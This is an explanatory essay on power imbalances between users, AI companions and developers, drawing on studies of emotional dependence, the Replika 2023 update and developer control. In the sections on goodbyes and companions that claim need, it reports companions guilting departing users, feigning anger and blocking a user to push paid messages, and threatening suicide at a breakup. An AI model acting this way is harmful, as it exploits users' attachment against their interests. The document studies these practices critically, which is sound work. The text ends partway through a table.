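# Power asymmetry and lack of reciprocity in relationships between people and AI assistants

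## What makes a relationship with an AI assistant appropriate

An AI assistant is software that people talk to in ordinary language and that plans and carries out tasks for them over an extended time, in line with their expectations. Some people use one to book travel or write code, while others talk to it every evening about a failing marriage. AI companions are assistants or characters used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users can grow attached to any of these, but the attachment is one-sided. A user may grieve, change plans or drop other friendships because of the assistant, which has nothing comparable to lose.

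Critics object to two separate imbalances in relationships with AI assistants. The first is between the user and the assistant, which can influence the user's feelings but is usually assumed to have none of its own that the user could affect in return. The second is between the user and the developer, the company that builds and runs the assistant. The developer can change the assistant's character, raise its price or shut it down, while a single user can do very little to the developer. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a company could still shut down an assistant that had real feelings, and protecting an assistant from outside changes would not give it feelings.

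### Power over the user

The working definition of power in this discussion comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) quotes two versions of it. On one version, A has power over B if B has no comparable way of doing back to A what A is able to do to B. On the other, A has power over B if A's decisions can affect B's interests or choices while A risks no similar harm in return. A user can cancel a subscription or write a furious review, but the company's loss of one customer may not be comparable to the user's loss of a confidant. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the definition to users, who can adjust settings, hold back information or leave, but cannot protect themselves this way from decisions the developer makes for reasons unrelated to their welfare.

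Having power over someone is not automatically wrong. Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that power can protect the weak from the strong. But he thinks it is in presumptive tension with individual freedom, people's standing as equals and collective self-determination, so anyone who holds it must meet standards of legitimacy and proper authority. He adds that small effects on each person can amount to considerable power when one organisation produces them across a population.

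The party with power, A, could be either the assistant or the company. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) describes computational systems as means of exercising power over people, which suggests that A is whoever runs the assistant. Manzini and colleagues write that any interaction between a person and a machine also includes the people or organisation that developed the machine. They use Lazar's definition only when they discuss developers. For the assistant itself, they rely on an older idea, the one-sided emotional bond, which Matthias Scheutz described for social robots in 2009.

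### A minimal standard

Manzini and colleagues try to explain when a relationship between a user and an assistant is appropriate. Chapter 11 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives nearly the same account. Five of the shorter paper's six authors list a Google affiliation, so these recommendations come largely from within a company that develops AI.

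They use "appropriate" in a deliberately weak sense, to mean "not inappropriate". They aim to find a short list of requirements that every such relationship should meet and leave the rest to the people concerned, since users reasonably disagree about what a good relationship with an AI would be. They treat whether anyone should encourage relationships that meet these requirements as a separate question.

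Four features of AI assistants make this question pressing. Assistants give human-like cues, such as fluent speech and the word "I", and remember the user across long series of conversations, which is roughly how people come to trust one another. They have agency, meaning that they carry out plans without step-by-step instructions, so users may hand over decisions as well as chores. They are general, so a child learning to code with an AI tutor may begin to confide in it. And because they do so much, users may depend on them for essential tasks in several parts of life at once, so a single failure would be very disruptive.

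The requirements come from values that various ethical traditions apply to relationships between people. Benefit doesn't belong to a single school, and the authors cite philosophical work on well-being. There is a presumptive case against a relationship that never does the people in it any good, or whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. Human flourishing comes from virtue ethics and concerns growth of character. The authors distinguish it from benefit because benefit draws attention to separate, short-term effects, and flourishing to how a life goes over the longer run. Autonomy, which means acting on one's own motives, comes by way of bioethics, where it was a response to paternalistic doctors. Bioethics puts it into practice through consent, which is valid only if the person has the capacity to give it, gives it voluntarily and knows the relevant facts.

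Care comes from care ethics, the tradition of Carol Gilligan, Nel Noddings and Joan Tronto, and centres on a commitment to meet another's needs. It is the value that bears most directly on unequal power, because caregivers nearly always have power over the people they look after. Care ethicists ask caregivers to be attentive, responsible and responsive, and to know the particular person well enough to help, but they do not ask them to give up their power.

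Manzini and colleagues pair each value with one risk and a set of recommendations:

| Value | Risk | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Direct emotional or physical harm, from disturbing output or bad advice | Test for toxic output and factual errors; monitor effects on users; check which groups are most exposed; have mitigations ready before release |
| Human flourishing | Fewer chances for personal growth | Work out how far to personalise, whether to monitor time spent, whether to serve present wants or long-term interests, and whether the answers vary with age |
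| Autonomy | Exploitation of emotional dependence | Never intentionally design for dependence; test for it and reduce it even where nobody intended it; give users a meaningful say without overtaxing them |
| Care | Material dependence without adequate commitment to the user's needs | Reduce harm when a service ends; learn users' needs through participatory design; work with relevant experts |

The entries for flourishing are open questions. They reflect the worry that an assistant that always agrees will leave users with less patience for people who do not. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with conversational AI, has a category in its coding scheme, "lowered tolerance for friction", for accounts of this change, but the category does not show how common the change is.

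### Emotional dependence

Attachment to an assistant can be as harmless as a child's attachment to a toy. Manzini and colleagues loosely use "emotional dependence" to describe attachment so strong that a person finds it very hard or even impossible to part with the technology. This threatens autonomy because someone who cannot face leaving will struggle to weigh reasons or refuse a request. A company could use the attachment to manipulate the user, for example into sharing more private data. In an extreme case, it could coerce the user, who would feel there was no acceptable alternative. People also depend on each other unequally, but Manzini and colleagues think the imbalance is greater with an assistant, partly because it is immune to the anger and disappointment that people use to keep one another in check.

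They recommend most firmly that developers should not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance by having the assistant tell returning users that it missed them. They want developers to take special care over this with vulnerable people. The paper mentions the recently bereaved, and Gabriel and colleagues name lonely people and children.

The word "intentionally" weakens the first recommendation. As the paper notes, people attribute human qualities to machines largely without choosing to, so dependence can develop when nobody meant it to, and a rule about intentions does not cover those cases. The second recommendation, tests for dependence and steps to reduce it, has to cover them. However, the paper only asks developers and researchers to explore such tests, without offering one or saying how much attachment is too much.

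One proposal is that these steps could be modeled on the professional norms of therapists, which combine friendliness with measures to keep an emotional distance. This seems a good fit for an AI tutor or a general-purpose assistant. It fits companions much less well, since their users came for closeness, and an assistant with a therapist's reserve would be a different product. That is a problem for a standard meant to leave each person free to explore what kind of relationship, if any, to have with an AI.

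Consent is the third part of the answer, and the authors want it to be ongoing. Accepting the terms of service is not enough, because many users never read them, and even a careful reader cannot foresee on the first day what a general-purpose assistant will be to them a year later. The authors would like research on how to show users the ways the relationship may be shaping their beliefs and preferences, how consent should differ between groups, and whether some things should fall outside standard consent processes altogether. They suggest shared decision-making in medicine as one model, where the doctor brings medical knowledge, the patient brings knowledge of his or her own goals, and they decide together. They also recognize that constant requests for consent would wear users out.

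### Material dependence

A user is materially dependent on an assistant when leaving or losing it would make them worse off in practical terms. The paper's example is a visually impaired person who could register for a healthcare assistance programme that helps with getting around cities, but decides not to because they expect their AI assistant to keep helping them navigate. Suppose the developer later drops the feature because the market has shifted or a regulation has changed. The user now has neither navigation help nor a place on the programme, while the developer has lost, at most, some revenue.

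Nobody in this story lied, and nobody needs to have felt anything for the assistant. The developer may not have known that this user relied on it. Each choice was sensible on its own, and it would not have helped if the assistant had feelings. One party still made a decision about another's daily life at little risk to itself, which is almost exactly Lazar's definition.

Manzini and colleagues make fairly modest demands of the developer. It should take responsibility for users' needs, learn from users what those needs are, and either acquire the competence to meet them or stay out of the field. If the service has to end, the developer should take appropriate steps to reduce the harm, but Manzini and colleagues do not say that the service must continue. In the navigation case, reducing the harm would presumably mean giving the user enough notice to join the programme before losing the feature,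 and perhaps helping with the application. They extend the point from practical tasks to love and companionship, citing users' distress when the companion app Replika lost features in 2023. They also borrow some of the moral reasoning behind the fiduciary duties of doctors and therapists, without claiming that the same duties apply.

People without disabilities can also end up in this position. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes how users rely on an assistant to remember their commitments, preferences and past decisions. If they cannot take that history to another company, they lose it when they switch, and they have more to lose with every month of use.

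### Arguing from human relationships

Manzini and colleagues admit that their sources are Western and that authors from elsewhere might have made different recommendations. They reason from what makes relationships between people appropriate, but admit that some properties of those relationships, such as reciprocity and mutual empathy, may be impossible with an assistant, and that some users may want an assistant precisely because it is not a person. They reply that the comparison is still a fruitful place to start, because several of the risks arise from exactly these differences. This is a persuasive reason to use the comparison to find risks, but it gives less support to the remedies, since a norm that works between a therapist and a client may depend on the therapist being a person.

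Another way to use human relationships is to begin with social roles. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), including Gabriel, start from the observation that the same behaviour can be right in one role and wrong in another. If a user tells a chatbot about feeling lonely and depressed, and the chatbot declines to discuss personal matters, that would be a serious fault in a mental health screener but might be a sensible boundary in a maths tutor.

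Their model, which they developed for relationships between people, has four functions that a relationship can serve:

- **Care** is help in response to need, with no expectation of a return.
- **Transaction** is exchange in which each side keeps track of what it gives and gets.
- **Hierarchy** is coordination between people with unequal authority.
- **Mating** covers sexual and romantic partnership.

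Each type of relationship has its own profile of functions that people expect or forbid, strongly or weakly. People expect close friends to care for each other without tracking who owes what. Between a boss and an employee, they expect hierarchy and transaction and forbid mating. In a US sample, these profiles predicted people's moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. Earp and colleagues stress that the model describes people's expectations but does not show that they are right, and they base their ethical advice partly on common assumptions about benefit and harm.

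They also include the developer, in what they call "layered" relationships, which they compare to a family with a nanny. The parents' relationship with the nanny is transactional, while the nanny's relationship with the child involves care and some hierarchy. An AI companion may likewise behave as if care were the norm, on top of a commercial arrangement between user and company. But if the nanny has to leave, decent parents will prepare the child because they care about the child for its own sake, whereas a company has no such built-in concern for its users. People who run an open model on their own computer are again an exception to the three-party structure, since they escape most of the provider's control.

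In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues examined whether people carry human norms over to AI. They surveyed 432 US adults, a sample representative by gender. Participants imagined the world in ten years and considered seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Depending on the condition, each relationship was between two humans or between a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants then rated how far each party should, or should not, behave in line with each of the four functions.

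They tended to resist care and mating norms where one partner was an AI, even in roles where they strongly endorsed those norms between humans. They also wanted humans to keep equal or greater authority in nearly every relationship, so that a human student would have the same authority as an AI teacher. Some answers did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions. On the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones, the difference was 0.08 for romance between teacher and student, which people rejected in both versions, and 0.15 for transaction between romantic partners.

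These are preliminary findings about an imagined superintelligence, and they come from a general sample rather than from people attached to an assistant. People with such attachments seem less sure of the rules. Interviewees in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), for example, wondered whether it was ethical to have a human partner and an AI partner at the same time, and found no settled convention to guide them.

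### One assistant in many roles

Role norms are most useful when the role is clear. They can determine how a tutor should respond when a student confesses to being lonely, where "care" and "autonomy" alone would not give a designer enough guidance. Role norms also allow for acceptable inequality, such as a teacher's authority over a pupil, which a definition of power alone does not distinguish from domination.

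Assistants drift between roles, so Earp and colleagues recommend that developers give an assistant a clear primary role with limited secondary functions, have it restate its limits when users push past them, and survey users periodically to catch changes in how they see it. A tutor could then offer some comfort without becoming a friend. But *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found that none of the interviewees and only a minority of the survey participants had been looking for companionship when they started. Most had begun with productivity or creative work. Developers who relied on norms for the intended role would have known little about where these users were heading unless they also checked for such changes.

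The minimal standard of Manzini and colleagues works better when the assistant's role drifts, because a test for emotional dependence or a plan for the end of a service applies whatever the user takes the assistant to be. It is vaguer about daily conduct. The assistant's role hardly affects the developer's control, though. If a user relies on the same assistant as a tutor, secretary and confidant, one update can take away all three. This is a reason to tie the developer's obligations to how deeply people depend on the assistant, regardless of the role the company intended.

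## Whether it matters that the assistant has nothing at stake

People restrain each other partly through feelings. Someone who lets a friend down sees the friend's disappointment, feels guilty and may behave better next time. An assistant can apologize, but it presumably feels no guilt. Critics think this makes attachment to an assistant risky in a way that attachment to a friend is not.

### The missing check

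Matthias Scheutz, who works on human–robot interaction, made this argument about social robots in a 2011 chapter, well before chatbots were good enough to confide in. He warned that a robot could use its owner's affection to influence what the owner did or bought. Empathy and guilt usually limit such influence between people, but a robot need not have either.

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue that AI poses a problem for moral responsibility because it isn't vulnerable to other people's reactions. They call this the vulnerability gap. Philosophers often describe a different "responsibility gap", which arises because nobody can fully predict or control what an AI system will do. Vallor and Vierkant reply that people often don't know why they did something either, and others hold them responsible anyway. On the view they adopt, which goes back to P. F. Strawson, being responsible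 is a skill that people keep up under pressure from others. Anger and indignation supply the pressure, and they work because the person who receives them can feel shame or remorse. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may be unable to say why, but she still has to face the patient, whose sense of betrayal may make her more careful. Software that makes the same mistake has no shame or remorse to appeal to.

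Manzini and colleagues apply the idea to AI assistants. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An assistant can affect the user's feelings, and the user can come to depend on it emotionally.
2. The assistant has no will or emotions of its own for the user to affect.
3. So the user's anger, disappointment or loss of trust does not restrain it as it might restrain a person.
4. So the assistant or its developer can exploit the user's dependence without meeting the check that usually limits exploitation between people.

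The argument applies even to users who know that the assistant feels nothing, because they can still depend on it and still have no way to make it sorry. It does require that the assistant has no feelings. Manzini and colleagues take no position on whether AI could be conscious, and limit their analysis to assistants that are not conscious.

### Unequal friendships

The philosopher John Danaher doubts that the missing feelings matter so much. He argued in 2019 that people can't directly observe what their human friends feel either, so they have to judge those friends by what they do. If a robot consistently behaves as a friend would, its owner has the same kind of grounds for calling it a friend.

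Some AI companions fail this demanding standard. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman told her companion to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised but then started again. Another argued with hers about the same habit, and it replied that sexuality was part of its nature. A human boyfriend who behaved this way would also fail Danaher's test.

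But if the companion had stopped, and had still remembered a month later, her anger would have done much of what anger does between people, without hurting anything. An assistant's lack of feelings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that nothing the user says restrains it. Whether a complaint changes an assistant's behaviour depends on its memory and training, which the developer controls.

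Other philosophers accept that something is missing and ask how much that matters. Aristotle's conditions for friendship include reciprocity, equality and mutual empathy. Helen Ryland argued in 2021 that friendship comes in degrees, so a relationship with a robot can lack some of these and still be a friendship to a lesser degree. Sven Nyholm is more sceptical. He and Lily Frank argued in 2017 that people want a lover to have chosen them, and that a robot would need far more sophisticated capacities than those available at the time to make such a choice. Their argument counts against full mutual love with a robot, but it doesn't rule out relationships that only partly resemble love or friendship.

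Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that people value some relationships that are not fully reciprocal, such as the one between parent and child. This example shows that a good relationship can be very unequal, but it does not remove the worry about sanctions. Although a baby can do very little for its parents, its crying affects them strongly. Critics of AI assistants can therefore accept inequality and still object that users cannot affect the assistant.

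### Users who say they are in charge

Some users think they have the power. Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who liked that a robot comes without family, friends or baggage: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." Users of companion apps can often choose a companion's gender, looks and personality. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who preserve a relationship by writing instructions for how their companion should behave, or by moving the companion to another company's system.

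This control is real, but it extends only to the assistant, not the platform. One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* recalled fearing that she would lose her partner to the "invisible hand" of the platform and its regulators. Choosing a partner's personality also doesn't protect users from becoming attached to it, and may encourage attachment. A companion that does whatever its user likes is further from the freely chosen love that Nyholm and Frank had in mind.

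If AI systems have interests, the imbalance could also disadvantage them. A user can insult a companion, rewrite its personality or delete it, and the companion cannot leave. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) asks whether people can legitimately exclude the things they design from moral consideration. A forum post, *human ai relationality is already here*, warns against treating a mind that is ready for a meaningful relationship as a mere instrument. On this view, the assistant may have a great deal at stake and no way to protect it. The user would then have reason to worry about their own conduct as well as the company's, and the company would have power over both the user and the assistant.

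### Can something without a will have power?

Lazar's definition of power presumably applies only to agents. Read literally, it would also give a river power over the farmer whose house it floods, since the farmer can do nothing comparable in return, but people don't expect a river to justify what it does. An assistant is more of an agent than a river, because it carries out plans and adapts its writing to the reader. However, it did not choose what it was trained to pursue, and it gains nothing from the user's attachment.

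Vallor and Vierkant avoid part of this difficulty by counting the people who build, run and regulate an AI system as parts of the system. They think the bigger problem is that these people are hard to reach, because so many teams and companies contribute to a system that no individual stands in the right relationship to the person it harms. They compare this to an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. The agent can feel the passenger's anger, but had no part in the cancellation and cannot fix it, so the anger achieves nothing.

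They also imagine a doctor who invented, built and runs a diagnostic system by herself. If it gets a diagnosis wrong, she may have no idea why, but she is clearly the one who has to answer to the patient. The software is as unfeeling as any other, but the gap has closed because the patient can reach the person responsible. This suggests that the machine's lack of feeling is not decisive.

The example of a companion that someone runs on their own computer supports the same conclusion. It is just as unfeeling, and the user might still become dependent and end up worse off. But it would be odd to say that anyone was exploiting them, since no company earns money from the conversations. The power in the usual case therefore seems to belong mainly to the developer. The assistant has nothing at stake, which helps explain why the user's ordinary reactions do not reach whoever holds that power.

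### Saying goodbye

The best evidence on how companies use one-sided attachment concerns what happens when users try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something interesting to come or described the companion physically holding the user back.

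The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. Flourish focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. Its companion has no more at stake than the others, so a lack of feelings cannot by itself explain the manipulation. The companies' aims and incentives seem to explain it better, but a comparison with one app cannot establish this.

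De Freitas and colleagues then tested the messages on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay. In another, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with an imaginary company's companion and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
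|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Anger was one reason people wrote more after a manipulative reply, often to tell the bot off. Their protests counted as engagement, so anger did not work as a sanction inside the chat. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, 43% replied politely and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

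Users may be able to punish the company instead, by quitting or warning others. The readers were much more willing to do this after the needy and physically forceful messages than after a neutral one. But the hint that there was more to say kept people longest and made them no more likely to want to quit, so users may not punish the company for its most effective tactic.

### Companions that claim to need the user

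An AI companion with nothing at stake can still say that it has a great deal to lose. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, thinks this gives companies a second way to keep users. Users who leave already give up a source of comfort, and if the companion seems distressed, leaving also feels like abandoning someone in need. He calls this "caregiving-system capture".

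Chen and Hiniker found several examples. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved it, and would not accept her word when she swore that she did. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another companion would act angry and block its user, who then used up her free messages trying to make peace and had to pay for more. A fourth threatened to kill itself when its user tried to break up with it, which frightened her even though she knew it was not a real person.

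These accounts come from 16 people, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted publicly about their relationships, so the accounts cannot show how often this happens. The cases also may not all reflect a company's plan. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on someone in a book who has a mental illness, and it may have been following that persona.

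The experiments with goodbyes also give De Freitas's theory only limited support. The bot was least effective at keeping people from leaving when it said it needed them, and guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. He and his colleagues had expected this from people who had known the bot for only 15 minutes. The theory predicts a stronger effect on people who are already attached, which they did not test.

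Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably written by teenagers. They divide perceived reciprocity with an AI companion into three parts: the companion responds to what the user says, it seems to share a history with the user, and it seems to be someone with a point of view. None of these requires the companion to feel anything. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

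The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample is weak evidence about teenagers in general. Still, some users in it feel obligated to something that, as far as they know, has no claim on them. Telling users that an assistant has no feelings may therefore protect them less than one might hope.

### Effects over weeks and months

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative controlled trial. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and talked about themselves. The 2,028 participants, all UK adults, each talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every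 weekday for four weeks.

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging at first on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Averaged over the month, people who used the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the cold versions. This sadness grew over the four weeks, while the feeling of being understood declined. The month of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less.

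This is good evidence that imitating reciprocity increases attachment. It cannot show how a lack of real reciprocity affects people, because none of the five versions had anything at stake. The trial also suggests that a company could build a clinging assistant by accident, because developers often train models on people's immediate reactions, and those reactions overstated how engaging the participants would find a warm model later.

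Two other studies examined the effects of using AI at all. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned regular ChatGPT users either to give up AI assistants for a time or to carry on, and found that those who gave them up became less lonely and socialized more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up AI companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, which the study links to less contact with other people. The study was observational, and most of the original participants dropped out. Both studies suggest that using AI can reduce the time people spend with each other, which could happen whether or not the AI had feelings.

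Comparing an AI with a human partner comes closer to testing whether reciprocity matters, and De Freitas describes two examples. In his own experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness in the moment about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another team's study, texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. This may be because, over time, it matters that the other person has a life of their own and could lose interest. The human pairs had also met briefly in person before they started, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so either difference could also explain the result.

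## The developer's power to change the relationship from outside

Most of the debate about AI companions is about what a companion would need to be a real friend or partner. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Benjamin Lange (2026) thinks this skips the earlier question of who controls the relationship, and from where. His answer does not depend on what the companion feels, and he thinks his objection would only get stronger if companions turned out to have feelings.

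### Three conditions for a relationship between two parties

Friends expect that someone who shows concern has made a commitment, that someone who hears a secret is accountable for how she uses it, and that someone who breaks trust can try to repair it. Lange argues that these norms depend on three conditions. A relationship must meet them to support the norms, though meeting them does not make the relationship good.

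Independence means that what each party contributes comes from within the relationship and not from an outsider's specifications. Upbringing and culture shape everyone, but a friend's character is still her own, and she can resist attempts to change it. A companion that runs on a company's servers fails this condition because the company sets its tone, limits and style and can change them, even if it can't always predict the companion's exact words.

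Non-control means that nobody outside the relationship can decide at will how either party behaves in it. A café manager can tell a barista when to work and what to serve, but cannot change at will how she chats with a regular customer. A developer can change how an AI companion talks to its user by introducing a new model, new hidden instructions or a new policy. Lange calls this "constitutive control", which combines the power to determine how something responds, alter it without its consent or resistance, and end it. An outsider might hold one of these powers over a person's human friend, but not all three.

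Non-substitutability means no outsider can replace or rebuild one party while the relationship formally continues. When a doctor retires, the patient begins a new relationship with another doctor. But a developer can replace the model behind an AI assistant overnight while keeping the same name and chat history.

The obvious counterexample is the nanny, whom Earp and colleagues used to illustrate relationships with a third party in the background. Lange replies that parents control the nanny's job but not her personality. They can ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else. A worker who must read every word from a script would be a harder case for Lange, since the employer controls most of what the other person hears. Even that worker, unlike an AI companion, could refuse or resign.

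### Why Roxane cannot answer Cyrano

A developer has unilateral relationship revision power when it can change how an AI system interacts with users while staying outside the interaction, where users cannot hold it accountable. A user can complain to an AI companion about a change, but the companion did not make it.

Lange illustrates this with Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words to woo Roxane. She addresses Christian, but Cyrano's eloquence wins her over. Roxane is deceived, but Lange thinks telling her the truth would not solve the problem. She would know whose words they were, but Christian could not answer for them, and speaking to Christian would still not reach Cyrano.

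If Roxane knew what Cyrano was doing, she could confront him. Users can likewise write to a company or campaign against it, and both Replika's owner and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have partly reversed changes after protests. So the claim has to be limited to saying that users cannot hold the developer answerable within the relationship itself. Lange accepts that a company can apologise or change a policy, but he regards this as a dealing between seller and customer.

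### The case that this is wrong

In Lange's view, it is wrong for a developer to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship while holding this power, but holding the power is not wrong in itself. He means that this is wrong other things being equal, so a large enough benefit could still justify a particular companion.

He argues for it in two steps. First, he takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the principle that people who deliberately lead others to rely on them take on obligations about that reliance. If a financial adviser spends months winning a client's trust with scripts and techniques that her firm designed for the purpose, the firm cannot then avoid responsibility by saying that it never promised anything. Companion companies likewise design named characters, long memories and gradually deepening intimacy, know that users will rely on the result, and profit from it.

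For the second step, suppose the firm meets all these obligations, paying fair compensation and giving notice of changes. But it still builds clients' deep personal reliance on the adviser while keeping the right to reassign her or rewrite her script. Lange thinks something is still wrong, because the firm has given clients good reason to expect a stability that its arrangements cannot support. On this view, a developer that does the same does wrong even if it never releases a harmful update.

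The second step is much easier to resist. Someone who does not share the intuition about the firm could say that any loss remaining after fair notice and compensation is an ordinary risk of life. Spouses also raise expectations of permanence that neither can guarantee. Lange's best answer is that a spouse who leaves is part of the marriage and shares in the loss when it ends, while a developer can change millions of relationships with one decision and suffers no such loss in any of them. This difference is real, but it suggests that the lack of answerability matters more to his argument than the disappointed expectations.

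Lange argues that users can have grounds for complaint even when they know they are using a product, because months of attentive conversation create expectations whatever they believe about the machine. He also argues that terms of service do not remove the developer's obligations, just as an adviser who has cultivated a client's trust cannot cancel her obligations with a line in the contract. These arguments work well against the charge that users were merely naive, but they are less convincing when an informed adult has weighed the risk of an update and accepted it.

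Novelists also have complete control over characters readers love, but a novel doesn't hold a personal conversation with the reader over months or invite her to expect commitment in return. People also depend on ordinary software, such as office programs, but they don't expect it to care about them.

### Commitment, vulnerability and repair

Lange traces three consequences of this arrangement. He calls the first "normative hollowing", meaning that the interaction invites commitment but binds nobody in it. If a woman checks in on a friend who is going through a divorce and then deliberately ignores her a month later, the friend is entitled to complain. An AI companion may check in just as regularly until an update stops it, but then nobody in the conversation has let the user down.

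"Displaced vulnerability" concerns the user's exposure to a company that sets the rules for the conversation from outside it. People who confide in a friend, by contrast, have usually heard some of her secrets and can confront her if she misuses theirs. Doctors and lawyers also have power over vulnerable people, but their clients usually have a problem before they arrive. An AI companion company helps create its users' vulnerability, and Lange thinks this increases what it owes them.

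The last consequence, "structural irreconcilability", is that nobody inside the relationship can make amends. A friend who betrays a confidence can apologise and slowly earn back trust, or refuse to. An AI companion can produce an apology, but it was not responsible for the update. Lange regards even the company's restoration of the old version as another product decision, not a reconciliation, though many users might accept it.

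### Companions that users host themselves, and general assistants

The argument doesn't apply to a companion that runs on the user's own computer, under the user's control, because no outsider can revise it. The companion still isn't independent, since the user can rewrite it at will. Lange therefore objects to outside control, not to artificial characters as such.

Moving a companion off its platform is often difficult. In July 2026, at least two large Chinese platforms withdrew companions that users had made, on the day new national rules took effect. The magazine feature *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) describes users who exported enormous chat logs and loaded them into programs on their own machines. Others decided that a companion with the same memories would still not be the same companion. One student could not export her conversations because somebody else had created the character.

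Lange also extends the argument to general assistants, though with less force. Their developers did not build them for companionship, but Lange calls it "constructive cultivation" if developers can foresee this use and let it continue. They should then either steer such conversations elsewhere or accept the obligations that come with them. This is especially important if, as *Large Language Lovers* found, most people with AI companions were not looking for one when they started. A calculator or a customer service bot falls outside the argument because neither invites lasting emotional investment.

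### Control over the shared past

Developers also have power because they keep the records. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* starts from the fact that people forget. Memories of old quarrels fade on both sides, which makes it easier to forgive and lets people change. Digital systems keep information by default and forget it only if someone designs them to.

The paper defines memory power asymmetry as an imbalance in which one party is far better able to record, keep, retrieve and combine the history of a relationship, and can use it selectively. In one example, a financial assistant reminds a user that he regretted his impulse purchases last January. The reminder is helpful, but it also makes the assistant the authority on what happened between them. In another, a user disputes a refused loan and the company cites archived conversations, while the user has no comparable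 record. Even if the company never abuses this imbalance, people may censor themselves when they know that nothing will be forgotten.

The paper predicts that the effects will be strongest in long, intimate relationships where a lot is at stake, and weaker where users can see and delete what the system has stored. It is theoretical and does not test these predictions, but they fit Lange's account well. After an update, a user may no longer recognise the companion, while the company still has everything the user told it. Making the companion forget more would be an awkward remedy, since people who want a stable companion usually want it to remember them.

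### Replika's 2023 update

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, tightened its age checks and also removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Replika companions that had flirted with their users for months now replied to advances with "let's change the subject". Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

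De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts in these forums from before and after Replika removed erotic roleplay. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. In total, mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of all posts. They found no similar jump in negativity in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal probably caused much of the increase in negative posts.

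Only some of the sadness was grief. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad, and judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and that 40 tied it to the loss of the person's Replika.

They also ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn. The experiment on coldness had 320 participants, and the one on improvements had 302.

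| Imagined update | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|
| **Experiment on coldness** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| Companion turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| **Experiment on improvements** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Companion understands language much better | 21 |
| Companion can love many users, and now loves over 600 others | 40 |

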